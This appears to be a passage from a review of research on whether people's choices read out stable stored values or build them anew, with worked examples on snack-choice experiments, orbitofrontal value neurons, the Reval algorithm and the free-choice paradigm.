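| Agreement between repeated choices | Best hit rate, pairs either certain or coin tosses | Best hit rate, all pairs equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

How consistently people repeat their own choices limits how well a model with fixed values can predict them. A model that predicts 72% of choices leaves nothing to explain if people agree with their earlier choices only 60% of the time, but it leaves a lot if they agree 90% of the time. The repeats should be far apart, since a passing craving or a memory of the last answer can make two neighbouring choices agree. A model that exceeds the limit estimated from distant repeats must be using information about the person's current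 state, which a model with fixed values doesn't have. Barakchian and colleagues gave people similar but not identical choices in each session, so their 72% can't be compared with such a limit.

Unreliable ratings set a second limit. If a rating has reliability r, its correlation with the lasting value is at most √r, or 0.76 for the taste ratings. Now imagine someone who always picks the food with the higher lasting value. In randomly drawn pairs, again assuming normal distributions, this person would still pick the higher-rated food only

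½ + arcsin(√r)/π = 78%

of the time. The pairs in the experiment were not random, so the comparison is rough, but 72% looks respectable next to 78%. Averaging two ratings of each food would raise the reliability to 0.73 and the limit to 83%, provided that the errors in the two are independent. If averaging improves predictions by about that much, the instability was mostly noise in the ratings.

### General tastes are steadier than particular ones

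Studies of food liking seem to support the readout view more strongly when they measure broad tastes than when they measure liking for single foods. In *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population*, 139 people filled in the same questionnaire twice, about 41 days apart. Their liking for savoury foods and for sweet foods, each averaged over many items, had intraclass correlations between 0.75 and 0.90. For single foods, *Assessing Food Liking* reports intraclass correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 on a questionnaire, except for broccoli, and 0.55 to 0.85 when people tasted the food.

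Measures based on choices can be just as stable if they pool enough choices. *Protein Valuation in Food Choice Is Positively Associated with Lean Mass* estimated from 84 people's food choices how much each person cared about different nutrients, and did so again a week later. The two estimates correlated at 0.97 for carbohydrate, 0.90 for fat and 0.71 for protein. In the two-week experiment, how often a person chose the healthier food had an intraclass correlation of 0.81.

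Averages across foods are steadier because temporary changes in single foods cancel out. But a general liking for sweet things doesn't help someone choose between two chocolate bars. If all the variation over time in the taste ratings reflected real changes in value, two foods whose lasting values are two standard deviations apart would swap places less than 2% of the time, while two foods half a standard deviation apart would swap 29% of the time. Stable general tastes are therefore compatible with frequent reversals in close choices, which are the choices the two views disagree about.

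### Risk preference

The longest records of stability concern people's appetite for risk. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. For some measures, people say how willing they are to take risks. For others, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. For the rest, which the reviewers call behavioural measures, they choose between gambles or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

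Correlations between two waves of a panel fall as the years between them increase, and simply averaging these correlations would mix random error with real change. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates the two. It estimates reliability as the share of the differences between people that is not due to random error.

| Type of measure | Reliability | Range across areas of life |
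|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Choices in risk tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a textbook standard: a retest correlation of 0.8 over one or two weeks. None of the three types reaches that on average, and the tasks that involve actual choices fall furthest short.

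Defenders of stored values can attribute low retest correlations to the tasks. The tasks may measure numeracy as well as risk preference, and it takes many trials to get a good estimate from noisy choices. A retest correlation also depends on how much people differ from one another. If everyone in a sample has a fixed but similar attitude to risk, the noise will be large relative to the differences between them, and the correlation will be low even though nobody's attitude has changed.

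Noise alone can't explain these weak correlations. Two measures of the same trait with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 could correlate at up to √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39, but the average correlations between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended more on whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life.

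People give fairly stable descriptions of themselves as risk-takers, but these descriptions correlate only weakly with what they do when offered a gamble. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that someone answering a question about risk draws on many remembered episodes, which would make the answer steadier than any one choice. If that is right, the stable quantity is a summary of past behaviour. The weak correlations suggest that people mostly don't consult this summary when they choose, at least in laboratory tasks.

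### Neurons that track what a juice is worth

The most direct evidence for the readout view comes from the orbitofrontal cortex. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain how such experiments measure value. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of apple juice and three of grape, a drop of apple is worth three times as much to it, and the value of every offer can be expressed in drops of grape.

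Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, and Padoa-Schioppa and Assad called them offer value cells. Others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, or which juice it was. These three quantities explained the activity better than alternatives such as the sum of the two offers' values or the difference between them. The activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right.

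A stored value should also stay the same when the alternative changes. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) reported that a neuron's response to one juice generally did not depend on which other juice was available, a property they called menu invariance. Such values guarantee transitive choices, because fixed values can't produce a circular preference. In a study that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe, patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made intransitive choices between foods more often than healthy people did.

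Studies in monkeys also provide causal evidence. Monkeys with lesions in the central orbitofrontal cortex largely fail to change their choices after eating their fill of one food, although their basic food preferences remain normal. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak electrical stimulation there disrupted the comparison between juices without altering the values of the offers. This fits a system in which valuation comes before comparison.

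The cells also keep encoding the same quantities for a long time. *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable* (2024) describes mice that chose between juices while researchers imaged the same neurons for up to 40 weeks. The neurons' activity drifted only modestly, too slowly to reorganize the circuit within a mouse's lifetime. This doesn't show that the values themselves are stable, because a neuron can encode the value of apple juice for months while that value rises and falls.

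### Value signals without a choice

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list several experiments in which monkeys made no economic choice and orbitofrontal neurons still responded as if to value. They propose that these neurons compute the value of a good whenever it matters to the animal's behaviour. If values came into being only through choosing, there should have been no value signal in these experiments.

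Imaging studies found similar signals in people. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews experiments in which people only looked at money, food, attractive faces or consumer goods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, rose with the value of what they saw. This activity also predicted how people would trade one kind of good for another.

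These results count against a strong form of construction in which only a choice can create a value. They don't show that the value was stored, because the brain might compute it when the item appears. The effects of satiety give some reason to think it does. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, monkeys chose between bundles of two drinks, and as they became sated on one drink, they demanded more of it in exchange for the other. The neurons' value signals fell along with the monkeys' preferences. A readout theorist can accept that values change with satiety and still hold that they stay constant for the few seconds of a decision. But a signal that tracks current value can't justify using one set of ratings for a whole session. In people, Zylberberg and colleagues found that values re-estimated after each choice fit prefrontal activity better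 than the original ratings did.

### The dispute over range adaptation

Menu invariance has a complication. Neurons can fire only so fast, and values vary enormously, from a scoop of ice cream to a car. Offer value cells cope by adjusting to the range of values on offer. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarised 937 responses from such cells with the equation

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V/ΔV

where V is the value of the offer, ΔV is the range of values in the session, c₀ is the baseline rate and Δ is the span of firing rates that the cell uses.

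Suppose a cell has a baseline of 5 spikes per second and can add up to 20 more. If offers of its juice run from 0 to 4, an offer worth 2 produces 15 spikes per second. If they run from 0 to 10, the same offer produces 9. The firing rate alone therefore doesn't reveal what the juice is worth.

In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, take this as a sign that the neurons don't encode value at all. They think the simplest reading is that the neurons signal relative preference. Such a signal would be a result of the comparison, so it wouldn't identify the values that supposedly went into it.

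Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had argued ten years earlier that adaptation explains the 1999 result better. Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, so it reflects recent offers more than the current alternative. Also, if the cells signalled preference, those for the less preferred juice should have a lower range of firing rates, but they have the same range as the others.

Adaptation would cause mistakes if nothing corrected for it. If apple offers run from 0 to 10 and grape offers from 0 to 4, and both kinds of cell respond as in the example, apple juice worth 4 produces 13 spikes per second and grape juice worth 3 produces 20. A direct comparison of firing rates would therefore pick the grape juice, which is the worse offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, changing the range of offers did not change monkeys' preferences, which implies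 that the circuit corrects for adaptation before the choice.

The defenders have the better case on adaptation, because a rescaled response can still encode value if the rest of the circuit accounts for the scale. Hayden and Niv's other objections are harder to answer. Only a minority of orbitofrontal neurons track value, some by firing more for better options and some by firing less. When an experiment uses only a few juices, a code for juice identity would produce some neurons of both kinds by chance. Hayden and Niv propose a test that could distinguish a value code from an identity code, though they knew of no one who had tried it. If the neurons encode value on a common scale, two 0.1 ml offers of juice, in a combination the monkey has never seen, should produce the same response as one familiar 0.2 ml offer.

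They also warn that if a value can change with every recent event, it can be made to fit any choice and therefore has no explanatory power. They direct this criticism at neuroeconomics, but it applies at least as strongly to construction models, which have to specify in advance how values will change.

Hayden and Niv suggest instead that the brain often learns directly what to do. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, an animal that learns this way may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them. It behaves perfectly, but nobody could tell from those tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. Sripada answers that such an animal still needs a common scale of reward to adjust its tendencies during training. That is a fair defence of value as a common currency, but it gives little support to the readout view,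 because if the brain uses value only while learning, there may be no value to read out when it chooses.

Two recent studies suggest that value coding is less orderly than early recordings made it appear. In one of them, *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings from 14 mice. Their earlier analysis had allowed each neuron to encode only one quantity. When they dropped this restriction, about half of the neurons encoded two or more. The value signals and the differences between layers of the cortex remained.

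Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, pose a more serious problem. They recorded 322 neurons in two monkeys choosing between drinks that varied in sweetness and probability of delivery, with a separate bar on the screen for each attribute. Only about 10% of the neurons at any moment encoded both attributes of the chosen drink in the way an overall value requires, while 20% to 30% encoded a single attribute. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at the sweetness of one drink, neurons tended to fire more the sweeter that drink was and less the sweeter the other one was. The pattern reversed when the monkey looked at the other drink. The neurons seemed to compare sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, without first combining the two attributes into an overall value for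 each drink.

Showing the attributes as separate bars may have encouraged this strategy, and juices that monkeys know as wholes may not encourage it. The result can also be reconciled with stable values, because the monkeys' choices fit a model that adds up the two attributes with constant weights. Such a model predicts the same choices as a comparison of overall values. Their brains could have stored the values of sweetness and probability without storing the value of a drink.

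## Testing whether values shift from one choice to the next

Ratings can miss changes in value that come and go within an hour, even if they predict choices as well after two weeks as on the same day. Detecting those changes requires many choices among the same items, in a known order. Zylberberg and colleagues ran their tests on such data, from the snack experiment that Bakkour and colleagues published in 2019. The tests need no second round of ratings, so other researchers can apply them to any experiment that repeats its items.

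### The experiment

Thirty people saw 60 snacks one at a time and stated how much they would pay for each, from $0 to $3. They then went through all 60 again and could revise their bids. The final bids serve as static values, which people state before the choices and which stay fixed in the model.

Each person then made 210 choices between two snacks in a brain scanner, with up to three seconds for each. They knew they would get to eat the snack they had picked on one randomly drawn trial. There were 150 different pairs, and each snack belonged to five of them. Sixty pairs came up twice, so each snack appeared seven times.

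People took the snack with the higher bid only 64% of the time. A DDM with static values treats the other 36% as noise.

### Predicting each choice from the others

Zylberberg and colleagues began with two forecasts of every choice. The first used only the difference between the two bids. The second used a score for each snack, which they estimated from the same person's choices on the other trials instead of from the bids. They left repeated pairs out of this analysis so that the forecast couldn't simply copy an earlier choice between the same two snacks.

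For 26 of the 30 people, the other choices gave better forecasts than the bids. This is a bit surprising, since forecasting from other choices requires estimating 60 scores from 149 choices. The method also has no built-in advantage. When the researchers simulated people who chose by their bids plus noise, the bids gave the better forecasts.

So the bids are a poor measure of whatever people relied on when choosing, but that doesn't mean their tastes changed. Someone with fixed tastes who bid carelessly would produce the same result.

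### Repeated pairs

The pairs that came up twice provide a more direct test. People were more likely to make the same choice both times when the two trials were close together, whereas fixed values would produce the same rate of agreement however far apart the trials were. The data contained 1,726 repeats, and the decline in agreement as the gap between trials grew was significant (p < 0.0001) after the researchers allowed for differences between people and for how close the two bids were.

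Something therefore carries over from one trial to later ones, though it need not be a value. A person who remembers picking pretzels over crackers a minute ago may just repeat that choice. To rule this out, a test has to pair the same snack with different alternatives across trials.

### Working Reval by hand

Reval, the algorithm that Zylberberg and colleagues devised, starts each snack's value at its bid. After every choice, it adds a fixed amount δ to the value of the chosen snack and subtracts δ from the value of the rejected one. These updated values, called dynamic values, apply the next time either snack appears.

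Suppose someone bids $2.00 for an apple, $1.80 for a pear and $1.60 for a plum, and let δ be 20 cents. The person makes four choices, and the values change like this:

| After | Apple | Pear | Plum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | $2.00 | $1.80 | $1.60 |
| 1. Apple over plum | $2.20 | $1.80 | $1.40 |
| 2. Pear over plum | $2.20 | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| 3. Pear over apple | $2.00 | $2.20 | $1.20 |
| 4. Pear over apple | $1.80 | $2.40 | $1.20 |

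The last two choices both look like mistakes when judged by the bids. With Reval, the third choice is still unexpected, because the apple is valued 20 cents higher than the pear when the person makes it. By the fourth choice, the pear is valued 20 cents higher, so the values predict that the person will take it again.

To measure the fit, the researcher converts each lead into a probability with a logistic function. If a lead of 20 cents gives a 73% chance of being chosen, a lead of 40 cents gives 88% and a lead of 60 cents gives 95%. The deviance is −2 times the sum of the natural logarithms of the model's probabilities for the choices the person made. A smaller deviance means a better fit. For the bids, the four probabilities are 88%, 73%, 27% and 27%, and the deviance is 6.13. For Reval, they are 88%, 88%, 27% and 73%, and the deviance is 3.76. The researcher repeats the calculation with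 many values of δ, refitting the logistic function each time, and keeps the δ with the lowest deviance.

In the real data, the best δ was positive for every participant and averaged $0.18. At that rate, a snack chosen the first six times it appeared would have gained $1.08 by its seventh appearance, more than a third of the scale. When Zylberberg and colleagues put the static and dynamic differences into one regression, the static difference was no longer a significant predictor. Values also rose more for chosen snacks than they fell for rejected ones. The researchers suggest this is because people look longer at the snack they end up choosing.

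The response times are the most convincing part of this analysis because Reval never uses them. Some choices that looked hard according to the bids were easy according to the dynamic values, and people had made them quickly. A DDM with dynamic values fit the choices and response times of all 30 people better than one with static values, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

### Running it backwards

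Fixed values could still explain all of this. If the person in the example had always preferred the pear but their bids misstated this, Reval would move the pear up and the apple down as the choices came in. The dynamic values would get closer to the person's true values without any change in taste. Chen and Risen had raised a similar objection to older studies of choice-induced preference change. Zylberberg and colleagues found δ close to zero in simulated choices, but the bids were the true values in those simulations, so this finding doesn't answer the objection.

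They therefore also ran Reval from the last trial to the first, starting from the same bids. If values are fixed, the order is irrelevant and both runs should fit equally well. These are the probabilities that each method gives to the four choices in the example:

| Choice | Bids only | Reval forwards | Reval backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Apple over plum | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| 2. Pear over plum | 73% | 88% | 95% |
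| 3. Pear over apple | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| 4. Pear over apple | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Deviance | 6.13 | 3.76 | 3.98 |

In the experiment, the forward run also fitted best and the bids worst, and the difference between the two directions was significant (p < 0.0001). That difference is the study's strongest evidence against fixed values, and it does not depend on whether people bid accurately.

The backward run beats the bids even though it uses later choices to explain earlier ones, because both runs connect the same choices with each other. In the example, the leads of the chosen snacks add up to 80 cents in either direction, against 20 cents for the bids. With a single δ, the forward and backward totals are always equal. The direction only determines where the corrections are made. The forward run makes most of them on late choices and the backward run on early ones, so the forward run does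 better when the late choices are the ones the bids get wrong, which means the bids have gone out of date.

A reviewer of Zylberberg and colleagues' paper asked for a simpler check of whether the bids predicted early choices better than late ones. They did, but only slightly, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.32). The researchers think they had too little data to detect it. Still, it is a little worrying that this more direct test shows only a faint sign of the bids becoming outdated when the other test shows it clearly.

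### A model with correlated samples

Zylberberg and colleagues then asked what kind of decision process would leave these traces. Their answer is the correlated-evidence DDM, which works as follows:

1. Each snack has its own sequence of momentary values. The sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each value depends only on the one before it. Over a long time, the values form a bell curve around a centre set by the snack's bid.
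2. Every 40 milliseconds, the model proposes a random change to the current value. It always accepts a change towards the centre of the curve. It accepts a change away from the centre only some of the time, and less often the more improbable the new value is. Otherwise the old value stays.
3. The model subtracts the left snack's momentary value from the right snack's and adds the difference to the running total, until the total reaches a bound.
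4. Both chains then pause. The next time one of the snacks appears, its chain resumes from where it stopped, even if many trials have passed. The first time a snack appears, its chain starts from the bid.

The size of the proposed changes determines how strongly neighbouring samples correlate. In the models that fitted people best, samples one second apart had an average correlation of 0.11. If the correlation fades at a constant rate, it halves about every third of a second. That decay is fast enough for accumulation to average out much of the noise, but a snack's momentary value can still shift somewhat during a decision, and the next decision about that snack starts from the shifted value.

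The researchers simulated choices from this model and ran Reval on them. δ was positive for every participant and about as large as in the real data. The forward run again fitted better than the backward run, and the backward run better than the bids. In the model, the forward run fits better than the backward run because the chains start at the bids and gradually become less related to them.

This result changes how one should read δ, because in the model an item's chain moves the same way whether or not the item is chosen. If the apple's momentary value is high, the person will probably choose it now and, since the chain resumes from there, will probably choose it next time too. The 18-cent gain in Reval comes from this persistence, not from the choice.

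The model also has each snack's value change independently, although a craving for salt should raise the value of pretzels and crisps together. It keeps a snack's value fixed between appearances, while a real craving might fade. The researchers call the model a proof of principle and say that other ways of linking successive decisions might work as well.

### Activity in the prefrontal cortex

The brain scans give some support to the dynamic values. Zylberberg and colleagues compared four analyses of brain activity during the choices. When the analysis included both values of the chosen snack, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the dynamic value even after accounting for the static one. The dynamic value alone also predicted activity there. Neither the static value alone nor the difference between the two values, which is the count of past wins and losses times δ, had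 an effect that passed the whole-brain threshold. Activity there therefore seems to follow the whole updated value and not merely how often someone has picked a snack.

This doesn't add much to the case against fixed values. If people misstated their bids, dynamic values would also estimate fixed values better than the bids do, so brain activity that reflects a fixed value would follow the dynamic values more closely. A forward and backward comparison for the scans could have helped, but the researchers did not report one.

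### Weak points

Zylberberg and colleagues applied the same tests to two other published snack experiments. In one, by Folke and co-workers, people chose twice between every pair of 16 snacks, and the forward run again fitted better. In the other, by Sepulveda and co-workers, 31 people alternated every 40 trials between picking the snack they liked more and picking the one they liked less. There, the two directions did not differ significantly, so the effect of direction, which is the best evidence against fixed values, appeared in two of the three experiments. Reval still improved on the bids in the Sepulveda data, but without an effect of direction, fixed values and inaccurate bids could also explain that improvement. The researchers suggest that the switching instructions may have disturbed the values in a way that Reval can't capture, but they have not tested this.

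A second gap is that Zylberberg and colleagues did not test an alternative mechanism proposed by a reviewer. In this DDM, values never change, but the running total starts closer to the bound for whichever snack the person has chosen more often. Zylberberg and colleagues agreed that this might explain the behaviour. The idea is plausible, since Gluth, Oberbauer and March also shift the starting point in *Understanding the dynamics of serial dietary decisions*, which models virtual shoppers who decide on one food after another. Their starting point moves towards leaving an item on the shelf, depending on the size of the basket.

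Response times could show whether past choices bias the drift rate or give one option a head start. In a DDM with constant bounds, a change in drift rate biases fast and slow choices equally, whereas a head start mainly biases fast ones. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* applied this test to six datasets, mostly from perceptual tasks, by sorting trials into five groups by response time. Models with both kinds of bias fitted best in five of the six datasets, but bias in the drift rate explained why some people repeated their previous choice more often than others. If past choices also bias people's slow snack choices, a head start can't be the whole explanation.

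Finally, the participants chose only between foods and ate nothing until the end. Hunger and cravings probably make food values less stable than most. Outside the laboratory, choosing something often makes it less attractive the next time, as when someone who has just eaten a bag of crisps doesn't want another. The correlated-evidence DDM cannot produce this drop, although the researchers think it could be added.

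### Order effects in other tasks

The order of choices also matters for things other than snacks, though not always in the same way. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* notes that monkeys tend to choose the same juice as on the previous trial, other things being equal, while the mice in that study showed only a weak tendency to do so.

In *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change*, Zhu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) had 48 students choose between 15 novel shapes in all 105 possible pairs. The researchers' model resembles Reval, except that the steps get smaller near the ends of the scale. Choosing a shape moves its value a fixed fraction of the way to 1, and rejecting it moves its value the same fraction of the way to 0. On average, the model gave 59% probability to the choices that students made, compared with 49% for a simple record of how often they had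 picked each shape.

However, the model starts every shape at the same value, and Zhu and colleagues did not fit a rival model in which students liked some shapes better from the outset. Their result therefore can't distinguish changing values from fixed values that the model gradually estimates. The students also rated the shapes afterwards, and their ratings were unrelated to how often they had chosen each one. This counts against the idea that choosing produces a lasting change in liking, and also against the idea that ratings and choices read out the same stored value.

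Banavar and Bornstein, in *Independent, not irrelevant*, analysed 636 people who chose between gambles, between money today and more money later, or between a sure sum and a lottery whose odds were sometimes partly hidden. No pair of options came up twice, so the researchers couldn't track an item's value over time. Instead, they tested whether a decision depended on how the problem had changed since the previous trial, for instance whether the difference in value between the options had grown.

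Based on choices alone, only 7% of people in the gambling task showed reliable effects of the previous trial, and nobody did in the other two tasks. But when Banavar and Bornstein modelled choices and response times together, almost everyone in the delay task seemed to be sensitive to the previous trial. In the lottery task, correcting for such effects changed some people's labels for risk or ambiguity. Everyone whose risk label changed went from risk-seeking to risk-averse, while ambiguity labels changed in both directions.

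An effect that appears in nearly 100% of people deserves some suspicion. Differences in value are usually large just after they have grown and small just after they have shrunk. If drift levels off at large differences but the model assumes a straight line, the model will need a correction that depends on the direction of the change, and this correction can look like an influence of the previous trial. The estimates from the delay task fit this explanation, because a given difference in value affected drift less after an increase and more after a decrease. Some of the effect may be real, but confirming that would require a model with a curved relationship between value difference and drift.

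Ratings also depend on their order. In *positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories* (2024), two samples of more than 300 people rated a series of food pictures, and their ratings of both appeal and calories were biased towards their previous answer. The number of calories in a dish doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so part of the bias in food ratings probably comes from how people make judgements in general. The same bias could have affected the bids in the snack experiment, which people also made one after another.

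### Choosing or a changing state of mind

The snack data leave two explanations open. Choosing a snack may raise its value, which would lead the person to choose it again. Or a slowly changing state of mind may determine both choices, with the first having no effect on the second.

The second explanation can produce much the same pattern as the first. Suppose someone chooses pretzels over biscuits 80% of the time in a salty mood and 20% of the time in a sweet mood. The two moods are equally common, and each lasts for dozens of trials. Two neighbouring choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while two distant ones match only 50% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the moods will see that pretzels are more likely after a choice of pretzels, and may conclude that people come to like what they choose.

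Perception researchers have struggled with this problem for longer. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated observers whose criterion for answering "left" or "right" drifted slowly at random. The observers seemed to repeat their previous answers, especially when the criterion drifted more strongly, even though those answers had no influence on the next one.

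One proposed remedy uses the fact that a later choice can't cause an earlier one. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* points out that a drifting criterion links an answer to the one before it as strongly as to the one after it. A researcher can therefore subtract how well each answer predicts the previous one from how well it predicts the next. According to Vloeberghs and colleagues, later work showed that this subtraction gives correct results only if people update their criterion in certain ways. They instead estimate the drift directly, which they can do with about 500 trials per person. The snack experiment had 210 trials per person and up to 60 drifting values, so the same approach would need far more data or strong assumptions about which snacks' values move together.

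Some independent evidence supports the idea that a person's state of mind changes between choices. *Pre-choice midbrain fluctuations affect self-control in food choice* links self-control in choosing food to midbrain activity before the choice. Zylberberg and colleagues told their reviewers that, in preliminary results from a task where people judge both the motion and the colour of dots, people gave priority to whichever had been more informative on earlier trials. Lee and Pezzulo expect something similar for snacks, since thinking about health during one choice should make health come to mind more easily in the next. They note that current models generally leave out this dependence on history. Their own data could not reveal it, because each snack appeared in only one pair.

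The most relevant recent evidence for the other explanation is about repetition. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, analysed 15 datasets with about 700 people, who learned by trial and error which abstract pictures gave the best rewards. People later favoured the pictures they had chosen more often and valued them more highly. A model that combined learning from rewards with a tendency to repeat choices outperformed all the alternatives the researchers tried. In one task, the researchers showed one set of pictures 50 times and another 30 times, so repetition depended partly on the design, not just on people's tastes. This is a step towards a causal test, but the extra trials also gave people more information about the rewards.

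### An experiment that could separate them

Looking at related snacks may not show whether a craving or an earlier choice changed someone's preferences. A craving for salt should raise the value of everything salty. Choosing pretzels might raise only the value of pretzels, but it could also raise the value of similar snacks. In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) propose a model in which people adjust their preferences to fit their past choices, and the adjustment spreads to similar options.

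Assigning opponents by coin toss would work better. The coin is tossed once for each snack with a middling bid. If it lands heads, the snack is paired with four opponents with very low bids, so it nearly always wins. If it lands tails, the four opponents have very high bids, so the snack nearly always loses. Later, all the middling snacks are paired with the same new opponents. A state of mind can't influence the coin, so on average it favours both groups equally. If δ is entirely an effect of choosing, four wins should add 72 cents and four losses should subtract the same amount, which puts the groups $1.44 apart. If δ only reflects a state of mind, the two groups should do equally well.

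The two sets of opponents should be alike in everything but their bids, because a chocolate bar may draw attention to sweetness and a poor opponent may make the item next to it look better. The choices are also easy, so if values change only when people deliberate hard, the experiment could find no change even though difficult choices do change values.

Letting people choose blindly is one way to keep the options close, because chance determines what they get. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* did this with faces. After the 21 participants blindly picked the face they preferred, they rated it higher than before, and their ratings of the other face did not change. When they had to pick the rounder face instead, neither rating changed significantly. The participants' state of mind could not have determined a blind choice, so the result favours a real effect of choosing, or at least of believing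 that one has expressed a preference. But the sample was small, and the experiment measured ratings, not later choices.

Researchers can also have some people choose and others not. *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model* reports an experiment in which preferences on a 10-point scale differed by at most 0.40 points between these two groups. Over time, the average preference moved by up to 1.07 points after a choice and up to 0.56 points without one. These are the largest gaps among many measurements, so chance inflates them somewhat. Even so, preferences moved without a choice, which an account based only on the effects of choosing would not predict.

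The experiment should also include pauses of very different lengths between trials. In the snack study, pauses averaged about three seconds, so the time between two appearances of a snack increased almost in proportion to the number of choices in between. Varying the pauses would let a researcher see whether agreement between repeated choices falls with the time that passes, as it should if moods change on their own, or with the number of decisions made in between.

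## Separating preference change from a measurement artifact

Psychologists were studying whether people come to like what they choose long before researchers applied the DDM to snack choices. Their usual method is the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of options, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Suppose someone gives two posters 6 points each, picks the first, and afterwards gives them 7 and 5. The gap between the chosen and the rejected poster has grown by 2 points. Psychologists call this growth the spreading of alternatives, and they have repeatedly found it with foods, jobs, music albums and political candidates.

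Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that the common explanation for spreading is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given something up. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory instead proposes that people work out what they like partly by noticing what they choose. In both accounts, the change in liking follows the choice, so spreading looked like direct evidence against fixed values.

### How fixed values produce spreading

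*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are noisy, so two posters with the same rating are rarely worth exactly the same to the person. The person chooses the one they value more, and because the noise is different in the second round, that poster tends to get the higher rating. Researchers who sort the posters into chosen and rejected therefore see a gap in the second ratings that was absent from the first.

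To calculate the size of the effect, suppose that the posters' true values and the noise added by each rating are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

1. Two posters get the same first rating, say 2 points above average. Half of the variance in ratings is noise, so the best guess is that each poster is truly 1 point above average. The variance that remains around this guess is 0.5 for each poster.
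2. The true difference between them therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
3. The person picks the truly better poster. The average size of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is √(2/π), or 0.80, so the chosen poster is better by 0.80 on average.
4. The noise in the second ratings averages out to zero, so those ratings put the chosen poster ahead by 0.80.

The expected spread is 0.80, most of a standard deviation, even though no value has changed. If the choices are as noisy as the ratings, the spread falls to 0.46. It disappears only if people choose at random or rate without error.

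The same mistake can arise without any ratings. In an experiment that Chen and Risen criticise, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third. They took the rejected one only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had made the first selection. This gap can appear even if the children's liking for the rejected sticker did not fall. If a child prefers A to B, three rankings are possible (ABC, ACB and CAB), and C beats B in two of them, so a child with fixed tastes should take B about a third of the time.

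Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated experiments with people whose preferences never changed. Ratings of the chosen and rejected items still spread apart after choices between equally rated items, but only slightly after easy choices. An easy choice mostly confirms what the first ratings showed, so it adds little information for the second ratings to reflect. Fixed values therefore predict the same pattern that dissonance theorists had long treated as distinctive evidence for their theory, on the grounds that only a hard choice should cause discomfort.

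### An error in the proof

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences and noisy ratings always produce positive spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), found a mistake in it. The proof assumes that two items rated D points apart the first time will, on average, be D points apart the second time. But a large first gap is usually partly noise, so it shrinks when people rate the items again. If this shrinkage outweighs the information from the choice, spreading is negative.

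The poster example shows both effects. When the first ratings differ by D, the true difference averages only D/2:

| Gap in first ratings | Average true difference | Chance of choosing the higher-rated poster | Spread with fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | +0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | +0.51 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 84% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | −1.04 |

Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that the spread is always positive when the first ratings are equal, and gave counterexamples for unequal ratings. They concluded that the old literature is still informative because, if the positive results were only an artifact, negative results should also have been common, unless they went unpublished.

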